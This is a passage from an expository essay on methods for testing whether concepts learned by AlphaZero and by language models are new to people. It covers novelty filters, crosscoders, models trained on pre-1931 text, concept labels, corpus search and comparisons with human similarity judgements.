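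| Q | 1 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 9 | −5 |

P passes at k = 1 and k = 2. The filter rejects Q, which passes at k = 1 but fails at k = 2 because the second human direction accounts for its largest number. At k = 3, both sets of directions can rebuild any vector perfectly, so every score is zero. This problem is less severe in the real layers, where the ranks are only about half the number of activations, so even a full set of directions would leave some vectors partly unexplained.

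P passes even though the human positions include (0, 0, 1) and the three human directions together can rebuild P exactly. The filter rejected Q and accepted P because of how prominent certain directions are in each set of games. A positive score therefore means that a concept fits the main patterns of AlphaZero's games better than those of human games, though the concept may still be present in human games.

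### An error in the printed formula

The published formula causes a problem for anyone trying to reproduce the score. Singular value decomposition splits a table Z into three others, written Z = UΣVᵀ. The preprint and the journal version both take the basis vectors from the columns of U. If Z has a row for each position, each column of U contains 17,184 numbers, one per position. A concept vector in layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

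The columns of V have the right length, one number per activation, and are the directions used in the example above. Schut and colleagues also describe their vectors as a basis for the rows of the table, which is true of V but not of U. Most likely, they either meant V or stored the tables in their code with a column for each position, which would make U correct. Either would be a notation error that doesn't change the results.

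A reader who copies the formula could still get wrong answers without noticing. In the toy example, the tables have as many rows as columns, so the calculation also runs with U. But U is the same for both sets of games, apart from possible sign changes, so every candidate scores zero.

### What the score measures

All the activations in the comparison come from AlphaZero. The human baseline consists of positions that grandmasters reached, encoded in representations that AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. It doesn't record what the players noticed, considered or rejected. If two grandmasters reached the same position through the same moves, one by following a deep plan and the other by luck, the network would produce identical activations for both.

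The filter can therefore err in both directions. It can reject a concept that no human has. Grandmaster games may pass through positions with a winning plan that neither player saw and nobody has noticed since. If AlphaZero recognises the plan, its activations for those positions will reflect it, and if this happens often enough, the concept becomes one of the main "human" directions. The filter can also accept as new an idea that grandmasters have known for years. They may understand a type of position well but avoid it because they consider it too risky, which would make it rare in their games.

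The comparison may also be biased towards novelty. AlphaZero trained on its own games, so it may make finer distinctions among positions from those games than among positions from human games. The team also computed every candidate vector from lines of play in AlphaZero's games, so even a familiar concept might fit AlphaZero's directions better than the human ones. Nearly 73 per cent of the candidates that reached the novelty filter passed it, although passing required a better fit to AlphaZero's directions at every k. The earlier steps may have already removed most of the familiar concepts, or the filter may be too lenient. To find out, one could extract textbook concepts from AlphaZero's games in the same way and count how many the filter accepts as new.

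Under the earlier definition, the baseline B is a sample of grandmaster positions and the measure of difference is the reconstruction error. A candidate passes if it is further from the human directions than from AlphaZero's. Because there is no fixed threshold, a candidate that is close to both can pass by a small margin. The baseline still has the advantage that AlphaZero never trained on human games. The study doesn't show whether the same comparison makes sense for a language model.

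### The test on grandmasters

The experiment with grandmasters comes closer to testing what people know. The four participants, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The puzzles were prototypes, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculated lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words.

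| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal version gives the fourth grandmaster's second result as 7 of 15 (47 per cent), but the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it and the preprint's figure of 44 per cent both fit 7 of 16. If 16 is correct, the grandmasters together went from solving 13 of the 52 puzzles to solving 24, or from 25 to 46 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, got worse on two and stayed the same on three.

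Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error indicates how far chance might have moved the average, and one this small would make the gain very secure. But 0.12 doesn't fit the other figures. If the total gain is 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, with scores rising on eight concepts and falling on two, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The improvement may still be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

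Puzzle difficulty could also affect the results, because the team assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random, and with so few puzzles a grandmaster could easily get an easier set the second time. For a grandmaster with 12 puzzles, one extra solution adds 8 percentage points. Schut and colleagues mention this problem, along with the possibility that players overthought some positions. They also note that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them the particular concepts. They argue that players at this level search for unobvious moves anyway, so priming should affect them less than it would affect weaker players.

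A control group would help show why the grandmasters improved. The study had one for the student networks, some of which trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but not for the grandmasters. If other grandmasters had studied the same number of AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and improved just as much, the likely cause would be priming or general practice. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right.

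Even a clear improvement would have shown that the concepts were learnable, but not that they were new, since people also get better at using ideas they already know. The grandmasters' failures in the first round are more relevant to novelty, because they are among the strongest players alive and still missed three quarters of AlphaZero's solutions. But they could have missed a move because they lacked the concept behind it or because they didn't calculate far enough, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

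In one of the prototypes, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The grandmasters' comments on the puzzles they saw included "something new" and "not natural".

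It is much harder to say what the concepts are. One covers the position described earlier, in which AlphaZero provokes a pawn move that later justifies giving up its queen. The same vector also picked out a position in which AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn close to its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. The authors describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, which would fit much good chess. They admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. To learn more, they calculated how the vector relates to known concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. Chess players already know both ideas, and neither explains why the vector groups the two positions together.

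## Does that test carry over to a language model?

Researchers can't apply the AlphaZero novelty score to a language model unchanged. The score needs data produced without human influence. AlphaZero had its own games, but a language model has no equivalent. The score also works only if human data leave part of a layer unused, and human text probably uses the whole layer. These objections, and a related one about features, are deductions from Schut and colleagues' published formula, not experimental results. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full filter on a language model. The closest studies compare one model with another, or train models on text written before a certain date.

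### The missing dataset

AlphaZero's games in the study were free of human influence and also showed the program at its best. It is hard to find text that meets both conditions for a language model. Weather readings and random strings of tokens aren't human writing, but they give a model little chance to use what it has learned. The model's best answers do use it, but the model learned to write those answers largely from people.

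Suppose a researcher uses the model's own text anyway. Pretraining teaches a model to match the statistics of human text. If a model matched them perfectly, its text would have the same main directions as human text, and every concept would score about zero, even one that people lack. Real models imitate imperfectly, so the directions would differ, but partly because of the model's faults. For example, if a model repeats itself more than people do, a direction that tracks repetition could get a positive score and be mistaken for a new concept.

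Web pages from the last few years also include a lot of chatbot output, so a comparison set of recent "human" text may already contain whatever is distinctive about the models.

### Why human text can rebuild any vector

The formula for the score has a simpler form. The directions in each list have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the error after k human directions is ‖v‖² minus (v · h₁)² + … + (v · hₖ)². The same holds for AlphaZero's directions, and ‖v‖² cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. This leaves

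score(k) = [(v · a₁)² + … + (v · aₖ)²] − [(v · h₁)² + … + (v · hₖ)²].

For the earlier candidate P = (1, 1, 2) at k = 1, this gives 2² − 1² = 3, as before.

Suppose a layer has d activations and the human table has rank d. The d human directions can then rebuild any vector exactly, so the human error at k = d is zero. The other error can't be less than zero, so the score there can't be positive. A candidate has to score above zero at every k tried, so no concept can pass if d is one of those values.

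The reason is easiest to see with two activations. If one human sentence gives (3, 1) and another gives (1, 2), then (5, 5) is the first plus twice the second. Every other pair of numbers is also a mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The calculation doesn't depend on whether either writer had the concept that (5, 5) represents.

AlphaZero's layer 20 already has this problem. Both sets of games span all 64 of its directions, so every vector scores exactly zero at k = 64. In layers 19 and 23, where Schut's team searched, the games fall far short of spanning every direction.

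A language model's layers are probably more like layer 20. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a model trained on old texts, gives a width of 2,176 activations, and a single book contains many times that number of tokens. Having more rows (tokens) than columns (activations) doesn't guarantee full rank, as AlphaZero's layer 19 shows. But human text would miss a direction only if every token ever sampled scored exactly zero along it, and a single strange misspelling could produce a nonzero score. The network's architecture may make some directions unavailable, but they would be unavailable in the model's own text too. Someone would have to measure the ranks to be sure.

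A researcher could avoid the problem by keeping k well below d. The score then depends on how much of the variation in each set of texts a direction accounts for. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by their squared scores, added up over all tokens. A direction that scores 1 on half of all tokens has an average squared score of 0.5, so it ranks above one that scores 10 on a single token in 10,000, which has an average of 0.01.

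With small k, the test mostly measures what each set of texts is about. For example, the direction for the *zwischenzug* in chess would be near the bottom of the list in general web text, but much higher in a model's answers to chess questions. If the test compared those two sets, the score would probably be positive, and the filter would accept a concept that many chess manuals explain. The filter could also reject a new concept whose direction is close to a common one.

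### Replacing directions with a dictionary

Because of superposition, a layer may hold more than d features. Once d of them point in independent directions, every other feature is a weighted sum of them, no matter what it represents. It is more informative to ask whether a few human features can rebuild a candidate. An SAE trained on activations from human text would supply a dictionary of features d₁, d₂, and so on. The human error would then be

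min ‖v − (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …)‖², with at most s of the c's above zero and the rest equal to zero.

In a toy example, the furriness direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the human dictionary contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1). With s = 2, the dictionary rebuilds furriness exactly. With s = 1, the best approximation is 0.8 × (0, 1), which leaves (0.6, 0) and an error of 0.36. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the dictionary as a third feature reduces the error at s = 1 to zero. Both dictionaries span the whole plane, so the original test gives the same result for each, while the sparse version gives different results at s = 1.

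The researcher still has to choose s. At s = 1, a simple combination of two familiar features counts as new, while at large s, almost anything can be rebuilt and the span problem returns. One could set s by checking how many features it takes to rebuild concepts that people certainly have. To interpret the error, the researcher also needs either a threshold or a second dictionary of the same size for comparison, and it is unclear where the second set of texts would come from.

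The dictionary is an unreliable baseline. An SAE that is too small lacks features for rare concepts, so the *zwischenzug* might look new again. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that SAEs trained from different random starting points produce different sets of features. A candidate could therefore count as novel against one dictionary but not against another learned from the same text. A careful study would train several dictionaries, test each candidate against all of them, and report how often it counts as novel.

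A worse problem, which better dictionaries wouldn't fix, is that a dictionary learned from human text lists what the model represents while it reads, and this may include things that no writer had in mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. People can do such sums by carrying. The network used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and researchers understood its strategy only in retrospect. A dictionary learned from that network's activations on ordinary sums would contain wave features, and the filter would count them as human.

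The AlphaZero score has the same weakness, since human games can pass through positions containing plans that nobody saw. The weakness matters more for a language model, which learns concepts in pretraining because they help it predict human text. Those concepts are therefore likely to be active on human text, and a filter that uses human text as its baseline would tend to reject the concepts that a model could have discovered by reading.

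### A reinforcement-trained model against its base model

One replacement is to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. The base model, which has only been pretrained, stands in for what human text teaches. The comparison is most useful when a program scores the answers, because those scores aren't human writing.

The main tool for this is the crosscoder, an SAE trained on the activations of two models at once. It turns both models' activations on the same token into one list of feature strengths, then rebuilds each model's activations with a separate set of directions, so each feature has one direction per model. If the base model's direction is close to zero, researchers treat the feature as specific to the tuned model. They measure this by dividing the size of the tuned model's direction by the sum of both sizes. For example, sizes of 3 for the tuned model and 1 for the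 base model give 0.75. The ratio is 0.5 for a feature that both models share equally and 1 for a feature that only the tuned model has.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders on two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one copy of each model to imitate worked solutions to mathematics problems, and another on the same data by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. Most features scored about 0.5 in every comparison. Imitation produced a substantial number above 0.8, some close to 1, while reinforcement learning produced very few near either extreme.

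The imitation result is a useful warning, because those models gained many features of their own merely by copying another model's solutions.

Shi's team then took five sets of science and common-sense questions and collected those that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the trained model on these questions and kept the ones that recurred in all five sets. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Switching them off made the trained models lose 14 to 46 per cent of their correct answers on these questions. Turning them up in the base models corrected 12.5 to 56 per cent of their wrong answers.

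Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge and wasn't using it. The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base models had answered every one of these questions wrong, so any disturbance that changed their answers could only help. Making equally strong changes to random features would show how much of the gain depends on the particular features chosen. If the conclusion is right, the features that improve a trained model's answers may be ones the base model already had but used less.

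*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly proposes that models trained to reason at length mainly learn when to use operations such as backtracking or checking a result. A rule for when to use them coordinates many operations over a long answer, so it would be hard to break into single features. If such a rule were new to people, a crosscoder might not find it.

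Crosscoders also show false differences between models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways this happens. Training the crosscoder can shrink the base model's direction for a feature to zero even though the base model has the feature, or the crosscoder can rebuild the same information in the base model from other features. The paper proposes measuring how well the supposedly new feature explains the base model's activations and dividing that by how well it explains the tuned model's. A ratio near zero supports the claim that the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally.

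Missed differences are common too. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares methods on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned narrowly to produce known changes. The new method found features behind the change in all ten models, while the older ones found them in four to six. So when an older crosscoder finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

A feature that survived all these checks would show that training gave this model something its base version lacked, but not that people lacked it too. In Shi's evaluation, Qwen3-4B-Base solved none of the problems from the 2025 AIME, a competition for American secondary-school students. Much human mathematics is evidently missing from what that model can use, and a feature acquired later could represent any of it. The feature in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* was likewise new to its model but not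 to people.

Using more base models would help. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models of different designs, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A researcher could use this method to check a candidate against large models from several companies and drop it if any of them had it before reinforcement learning. However, the paper's crosscoders were trained on web pages and chat logs, where a feature that is active only when a model works through a hard problem might not appear.

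### Model-written reasoning against human text

Models trained by reinforcement learning often write long chains of reasoning before answering. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning may drift away from anything a person would write. These chains are a language model's closest equivalent to AlphaZero's games. A researcher could run them and a collection of human texts through the same model, learn a dictionary from the activations on each set, and look for concepts that only the dictionary from the model's reasoning can reconstruct.

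The two kinds of text differ in many ways that have nothing to do with new concepts. Model reasoning is full of words such as "Wait", which precede a correction. People also correct themselves constantly while they think, but they delete most of their false starts before publishing. A direction for "I should check that last step" could therefore be prominent in the model's reasoning and rare in books, and the filter would then accept it as new even though it represents a common human habit.

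Matching the topics would remove some of these differences. The human texts could be solutions to the same problems, preferably with transcripts of mathematicians thinking aloud, which preserve false starts. If a concept still passed, the model would be using it in its own work on problems where the sampled people didn't use it, or didn't mention it. It might be a concept that other people use, or a harmless verbal habit that training happened to reinforce.

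### Late checkpoints against early ones

Schut's team compared two late, superhuman versions of AlphaZero, but only to choose positions. Language models have no overall rating that would justify a similar comparison. A later pretraining checkpoint (a saved version of the model) may differ from an earlier one mainly because it has learned rarer words and facts, so a feature that appears late is likely to represent something people know but seldom write about.

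Checkpoints from reinforcement learning are more promising, particularly on a task where a program can check the answers and the model has already surpassed the best humans. A feature that first appears after the model surpasses them can't explain how the model reached human level, but it could still be a textbook idea that the model hadn't used before.

Shi and colleagues did compare checkpoints, although they weren't looking for novelty. They saved one every fifth of an epoch (a pass through the training data) and listed the 50 features most specific to each. The lists overlapped heavily from one checkpoint to the next under imitation, but hardly at all under reinforcement learning until near the end. A candidate found at one checkpoint might be gone by the next, so a novelty test should require it to persist across checkpoints.

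Some of the turnover could be an artefact, because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and Shi's team point out that separately trained crosscoders can learn entirely different features. But the lists for imitation overlapped even though they also came from separate crosscoders, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Models trained on text before a cutoff date

Nobody knows the right answer to any of these comparisons in advance, which weakens them all. Researchers can get around this by using models trained only on old text. If a model was trained on nothing written after 1930, they can test it for concepts that they already know people developed later.

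In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 account of computing machines or a 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, but they report no such discovery.

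In their closest experiment, they give the model a few example programs in Python, a language that didn't exist until decades later, and ask it to write new ones. It sometimes succeeds, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, which is reasonable, but people had understood those for centuries, and the concept that did come later, the computer program, was already in the prompt.

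#### Leaks

The method depends on keeping later knowledge out, which is difficult. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. According to its model card, the standard version of GPT-1900 learned from some text written after 1900, so the project also has a stricter version. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, list the usual sources of leaks, such as library stamps, web addresses and notes by modern editors. They removed what they could from the 54 billion tokens used to train their model, TypewriterLM, but accept that some leakage probably remains.

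Training a model to answer questions can introduce more modern influence. Levine's team used a current Claude model to judge talkie's replies during that stage, and they acknowledge that this shaped talkie's behaviour in modern ways. Luo's team instead took their model's training answers from old books, and allowed only words from the source passage plus a short list of function words. Base models skip this stage, so they are safer for a novelty test.

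Both teams check the cutoff by measuring how unlikely descriptions of historical events are under the model, in bits per byte. If a model gives a ten-byte phrase a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰, the phrase scores ten bits, or one bit per byte. Less likely phrases of the same length score higher. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Descriptions of later events scored higher under models with historical cutoffs, while scores under the modern Llama-3.1-8B stayed fairly level throughout. This is good evidence that most later knowledge is absent from the historical models, but an average over many events can't rule out a leak about one particular invention.

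#### What a discovery would show

If a model with no leaks arrived at a later concept, that would be strong evidence that training on human text can produce a concept the text doesn't contain. No comparison between two modern models can establish this so directly. But the date of an invention is a poor guide to when its idea was new. Levine and colleagues also include a helicopter patent from 1935 among their examples, and people had been designing and describing helicopters long before 1930. A model trained on German scientific papers up to 1899 might reproduce Mendel's laws because Mendel's own paper was in its training text. Researchers would have to search the training text for the idea and for its pieces, as Swanson did with fish oil.

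The question can give the idea away too. If a researcher asks a 1930 model whether a machine could follow instructions stored in its own memory, the question already supplies the main idea. Looking for the concept in the model's activations avoids the leading question but requires labelled examples. With 2,176 activations and only a few hundred examples, a linear classifier can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The classifier would have to work on new examples, and changing the activations along the direction it finds would have to alter the model's answers, before anyone could say that the model has the concept.

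Failure is also hard to interpret. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to each answer, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write answers. A model trained on old text might therefore represent part of a later idea and still be unable to explain it.

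Tests of activations can miss knowledge in the same way. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) reports a test on ChronoGPT, a family of models whose training text stops in different years. The researchers gave the models Wikipedia biographies written before their subjects died and tried to predict the year of death from the activations. For 76 biographies from 2007, the correlation between the predicted and true order of deaths was −0.39 with the 2007 model and −0.05 with the 2024 model. The 2024 model could have read about these deaths, but the test found no useful trace of them. In a control that changed the opening of each text, apparently to include the answer, the correlation was 0.98.

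Novelty tests should include a control concept, as another experiment in the study does. That experiment measures how the representation of earthquakes shifts between models with different cutoffs, then subtracts the shift for a control such as floods. Without this step, a general difference between two models could look like a change in one concept.

#### Using old text to test the filter

Old text may be most useful for checking whether a novelty filter works. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, which has the same design but was trained on web text. A researcher could run text from before 1931 and modern text through the twin, treating the old text as the human baseline and the modern text as the counterpart of AlphaZero's games. The filter should accept "software" as new and reject "telegraph". If the span argument is right, the original score would fail this test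 at full k, because everything, including "software", would score zero. A sparse dictionary learned from the old text might do better.

The old text would need careful preparation, because much of it was transcribed by machine from scanned pages. In Levine's experiments, models trained on such transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Unless both sets of texts are equally clean, scanning errors could outweigh the other differences between them. Success would also be limited evidence, because people later developed every concept in the test. A filter that recognises "software" as new to 1930 might still miss a concept that people would struggle to form.

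## Can a concept be checked against what people have named, written or judged?

A researcher who has no human-free text for comparison can instead compare a model's concepts with a record of what people know, such as a list of named concepts, a collection of writing, or people's judgements about which things are alike. With any of these, the researcher may accept a familiar concept as new because the record omits it, or reject a new concept because it looks like something in the record.

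### Named concepts

Guide Labs built a list of named concepts into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports about 33,000 "known" concepts, for which the training text had labels, and about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model learned without labels.

In an ordinary language model, the last layer's activations go straight to the step that scores every possible next token. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a model that adds a step before the scoring. The model computes a strength between 0 and 1 for each concept, multiplies each concept's vector by its strength, and uses the sum in place of the original activations.

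The labels apply to chunks of text, not individual tokens. A chunk might be labelled "apology" because somebody apologises somewhere in it. If the model gives the chunk's three tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for that concept, the probability that the concept appears at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes this probability towards 1 when the chunk has the label.

Training also pushes the unlabelled concepts to represent whatever the labels don't cover. If a token's activations are (3, 4) and the labelled concepts account for (3, 1), the unlabelled concepts have to supply the remaining (0, 3). A penalty also discourages the labelled and unlabelled parts from varying together across a batch of text. In effect, training filters for novelty relative to the list of labels. However, the penalty could wrongly work against some new concepts. One that came up mainly in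 contracts would vary together with the known concept "legal", so training would discourage the model from representing it separately.

#### Reading concepts off the vocabulary

Nobody labelled the discovered concepts, so Guide Labs has to work out afterwards what they represent. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes a simple method. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector that the model uses to score it as the next token. Scoring this vector against a concept's vector, as for furriness earlier, shows how strongly the concept promotes that token. The researchers list the tokens with the highest scores and look for a theme.

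For example, suppose a concept's vector is (1, 2) and the vector for "colour" is (1, 3). The score for "colour" is then 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. If the vectors for "favour", "color" and "table" are (2, 2), (1, −1) and (2, −1), their scores are 6, −1 and 0. The top tokens are "colour" and "favour", so a researcher might label the concept "British spelling".

British spelling is one of the company's examples. The others include "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, typing errors and broken Unicode (garbled characters that appear when software misreads a file). Guide Labs calls these concepts novel, meaning "concepts it was never explicitly trained to learn". They are new relative to the label list, but copy editors already know about British spelling and typing errors, and programmers have complained about broken Unicode for decades. People have named far more concepts than the 33,000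 on the list. English Wikipedia alone has about seven million articles.

The same post opens with the questions of what knowledge lay behind AlphaGo's move 37 and what lets language models solve open problems in mathematics. Its examples don't help answer either question. They show that the model organised its representations in ways that nobody specified, but a model can do that without having any concept that is new to people.

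The company also scored the quality of the concepts, though these scores have no bearing on novelty. Known concepts mostly scored 0.35 to 0.45 on a measure of coherence computed from the model's representations, and discovered ones scored 0.20 to 0.30, with a lot of overlap. A language model rated both groups about equally useful, around 5 to 7 out of 10. It based these ratings on each concept's top tokens and label, so a well-known idea such as British spelling could score very well.

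Training penalised overlap between the known and discovered concepts, so we should expect some separation between the two groups even if every discovered concept is familiar. Guide Labs nonetheless takes a two-dimensional map, which shows the groups in separate but neighbouring regions, as confirmation that they differ in structure.

Identifying a concept from its top tokens also favours familiar concepts, because a researcher has to recognise what the tokens have in common. If they seem unrelated, the concept might be new or it might be noise. Some of the model's knowledge is also outside the listed concepts. Guide Labs attributes over 84 per cent of the contribution to token scores to the known and discovered concepts together, and the rest to a residual that holds whatever those concepts don't capture.

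#### A larger list

Wikidata, a public database of facts, names far more things than the Steerling labels do. Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, compared it with 21 language models. They gave each of 20,000 common English words two positions, one in a language model's vector space and one in a space computed from Wikidata's links. Using 80 per cent of the words, they rotated and scaled the model's space to fit the Wikidata space as closely as possible, then checked where the other 4,000 words landed. In the best case, with an OpenAI model, the correct word was among the 50 nearest in the Wikidata space for more than 60 per cent of them, compared with 1.25 per cent by chance. Larger models generally matched better.

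The words that landed in the wrong place aren't evidence of new concepts. For the same OpenAI model and one version of the Wikidata space, the match rate was 81 per cent for words with a single meaning and 68 per cent for words with four or more. A word like "bank" has one position in each space, and the two positions may reflect different mixtures of its meanings. The test also can't find an unnamed concept, because it includes only English words.

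### Written text

A corpus (a large collection of text) covers much more than a list of names, and software can now search one of almost any size. Several of these tools use infini-gram, a search engine that counts how often any string occurs. *Infini-gram* (2024) scaled it to a trillion tokens. The engine is fast because it uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All the occurrences of "lovely little old" are therefore next to each other in the list, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, about 40 times for a trillion positions.

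Infini-gram can also predict text by finding the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus and checking what usually comes next (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Suppose "old house on the" never occurs, but "house on the" occurs eight times and "hill" follows it in six of them. The predicted probability of "hill" is 6/8, or 0.75. If a language model predicts well where this rule fails, it must be using something more general than stored strings, which is much more likely to be ordinary grammar than a new concept.

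*OLMoTrace* (2025) applies this kind of search to a model's answers. Within seconds, it highlights passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the model's training data, and shows the documents that contain them. A highlighted passage has to consist of whole words, can't run across a full stop or line break, and can't be part of a longer match. The tool searches everything its three supported OLMo models were trained on, so the baseline is unusually complete. Outsiders can't do the same for most commercial models, because companies often keep their training data private.

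*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) introduces the Creativity Index, which scores a text by how little of it can be rebuilt from snippets already on the web, counting near-verbatim matches as well as exact ones. Distinguished authors such as Hemingway scored higher than other human writers. The index also outperformed a leading supervised detector at telling machine text from human text in five of six domains.

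The index measures originality of wording. Hemingway could describe a fishing trip in sentences nobody had written before, using only concepts his readers already had. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was a new idea, but someone could state it almost entirely in phrases from existing medical articles.

#### Strings and ideas

Computer code shows how easily a string search can miss an idea when the text changes. Renaming a program's variables changes its text but not what it does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could still find the original source after such changes. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source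 ranked in the results. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces, and many unrelated programs contain the same pieces.

Prose has the same problem, because people can express one idea in many ways. One of the automated labels quoted earlier began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". That exact phrase may never have appeared in a grammar book, but grammarians would recognize the idea. A researcher who looked only for exact matches would mistake many familiar concepts for new ones.

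A match can also mislead. A search for documents that mention both fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome would find a library catalogue that lists them on different pages, even if nobody had connected the two.

These tools have a more basic problem when applied to a feature. The passages researchers use to describe a feature usually come from human text. If that text is in the corpus, a search will find all of them, even if nobody had noticed what they have in common.

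Suppose a model trained only on eighteenth-century text had a feature that was active on accounts of a bank run, an arms race and a stampede. In each case the process strengthens itself, which people now call positive feedback. For example, frightened depositors withdraw their money, which weakens the bank and frightens other depositors. The corpus would contain all three accounts, but there might well be no passage that groups them together. To check, a researcher would have to search the corpus for anyone who compared the cases or stated the general idea, even in different words from ours.

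A language model could help by comparing the meanings of passages instead of their wording. But the comparison would depend on that model's representations, which are part of what the researcher is trying to test. People would still have to read the closest matches and decide whether any expresses the idea.

Corpus search helps with some narrower questions. A researcher can count how often two subjects occur in the same document, which is close to Swanson's test for unconnected literatures, and then read the documents that mention both. Counts can also reveal tacit rules such as English adjective order, if "lovely little old" is common and "old little lovely" is almost absent.

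### Human judgements

People can also show what they know by judging which things are alike, without naming or describing the concept they are using. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared such judgements with the representations in a range of base models, mainly LLaMA3-70B.

The team first got a representation of each concept from the model by using a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description and supplies the word. Each prompt contained one or more worked examples followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". The team took the model's activations just before it answered as its representation of the concept, in this case the moon. LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 79.5 per cent of the time after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24. The objects described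 came from THINGS, a database that psychologists use to study how people think about everyday objects.

In one comparison, people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The researchers computed how similar the model's representations of each pair were and counted the object outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. If "cat" and "dog" are the most similar pair, "hammer" is the odd one out. The other comparisons used ratings of how similar two words are, the categories people put objects into, and ratings of features such as the speed of different animals.

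| Comparison with people | LLaMA3-70B | FastText (older word vectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings (rank correlation) | 0.776 | 0.464 |
| Odd one out (agreement) | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Categories (agreement) | 90.6% | 77.9% |

The correlation with people's feature ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature. It was weakest for ratings of clothes by age.

The odd-one-out score is low partly because people often disagree about these choices. Xu and colleagues estimate from the disagreement that the highest achievable score is about 67.7 per cent. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent, so the model got about 56 per cent of the way from guessing to that maximum. It did worst where people's choices depended on colour or texture.

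#### Typical birds and compressed categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). They used three psychology studies from the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Participants had rated how typical each item was of its category. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a bat, which a few people might call a bird.

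The researchers took the vectors for these items from more than 40 models and grouped them with k-means, a standard method for finding tight clusters. They scored how well the groups matched the human categories, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Scores were around 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat some models a hundred times its size.

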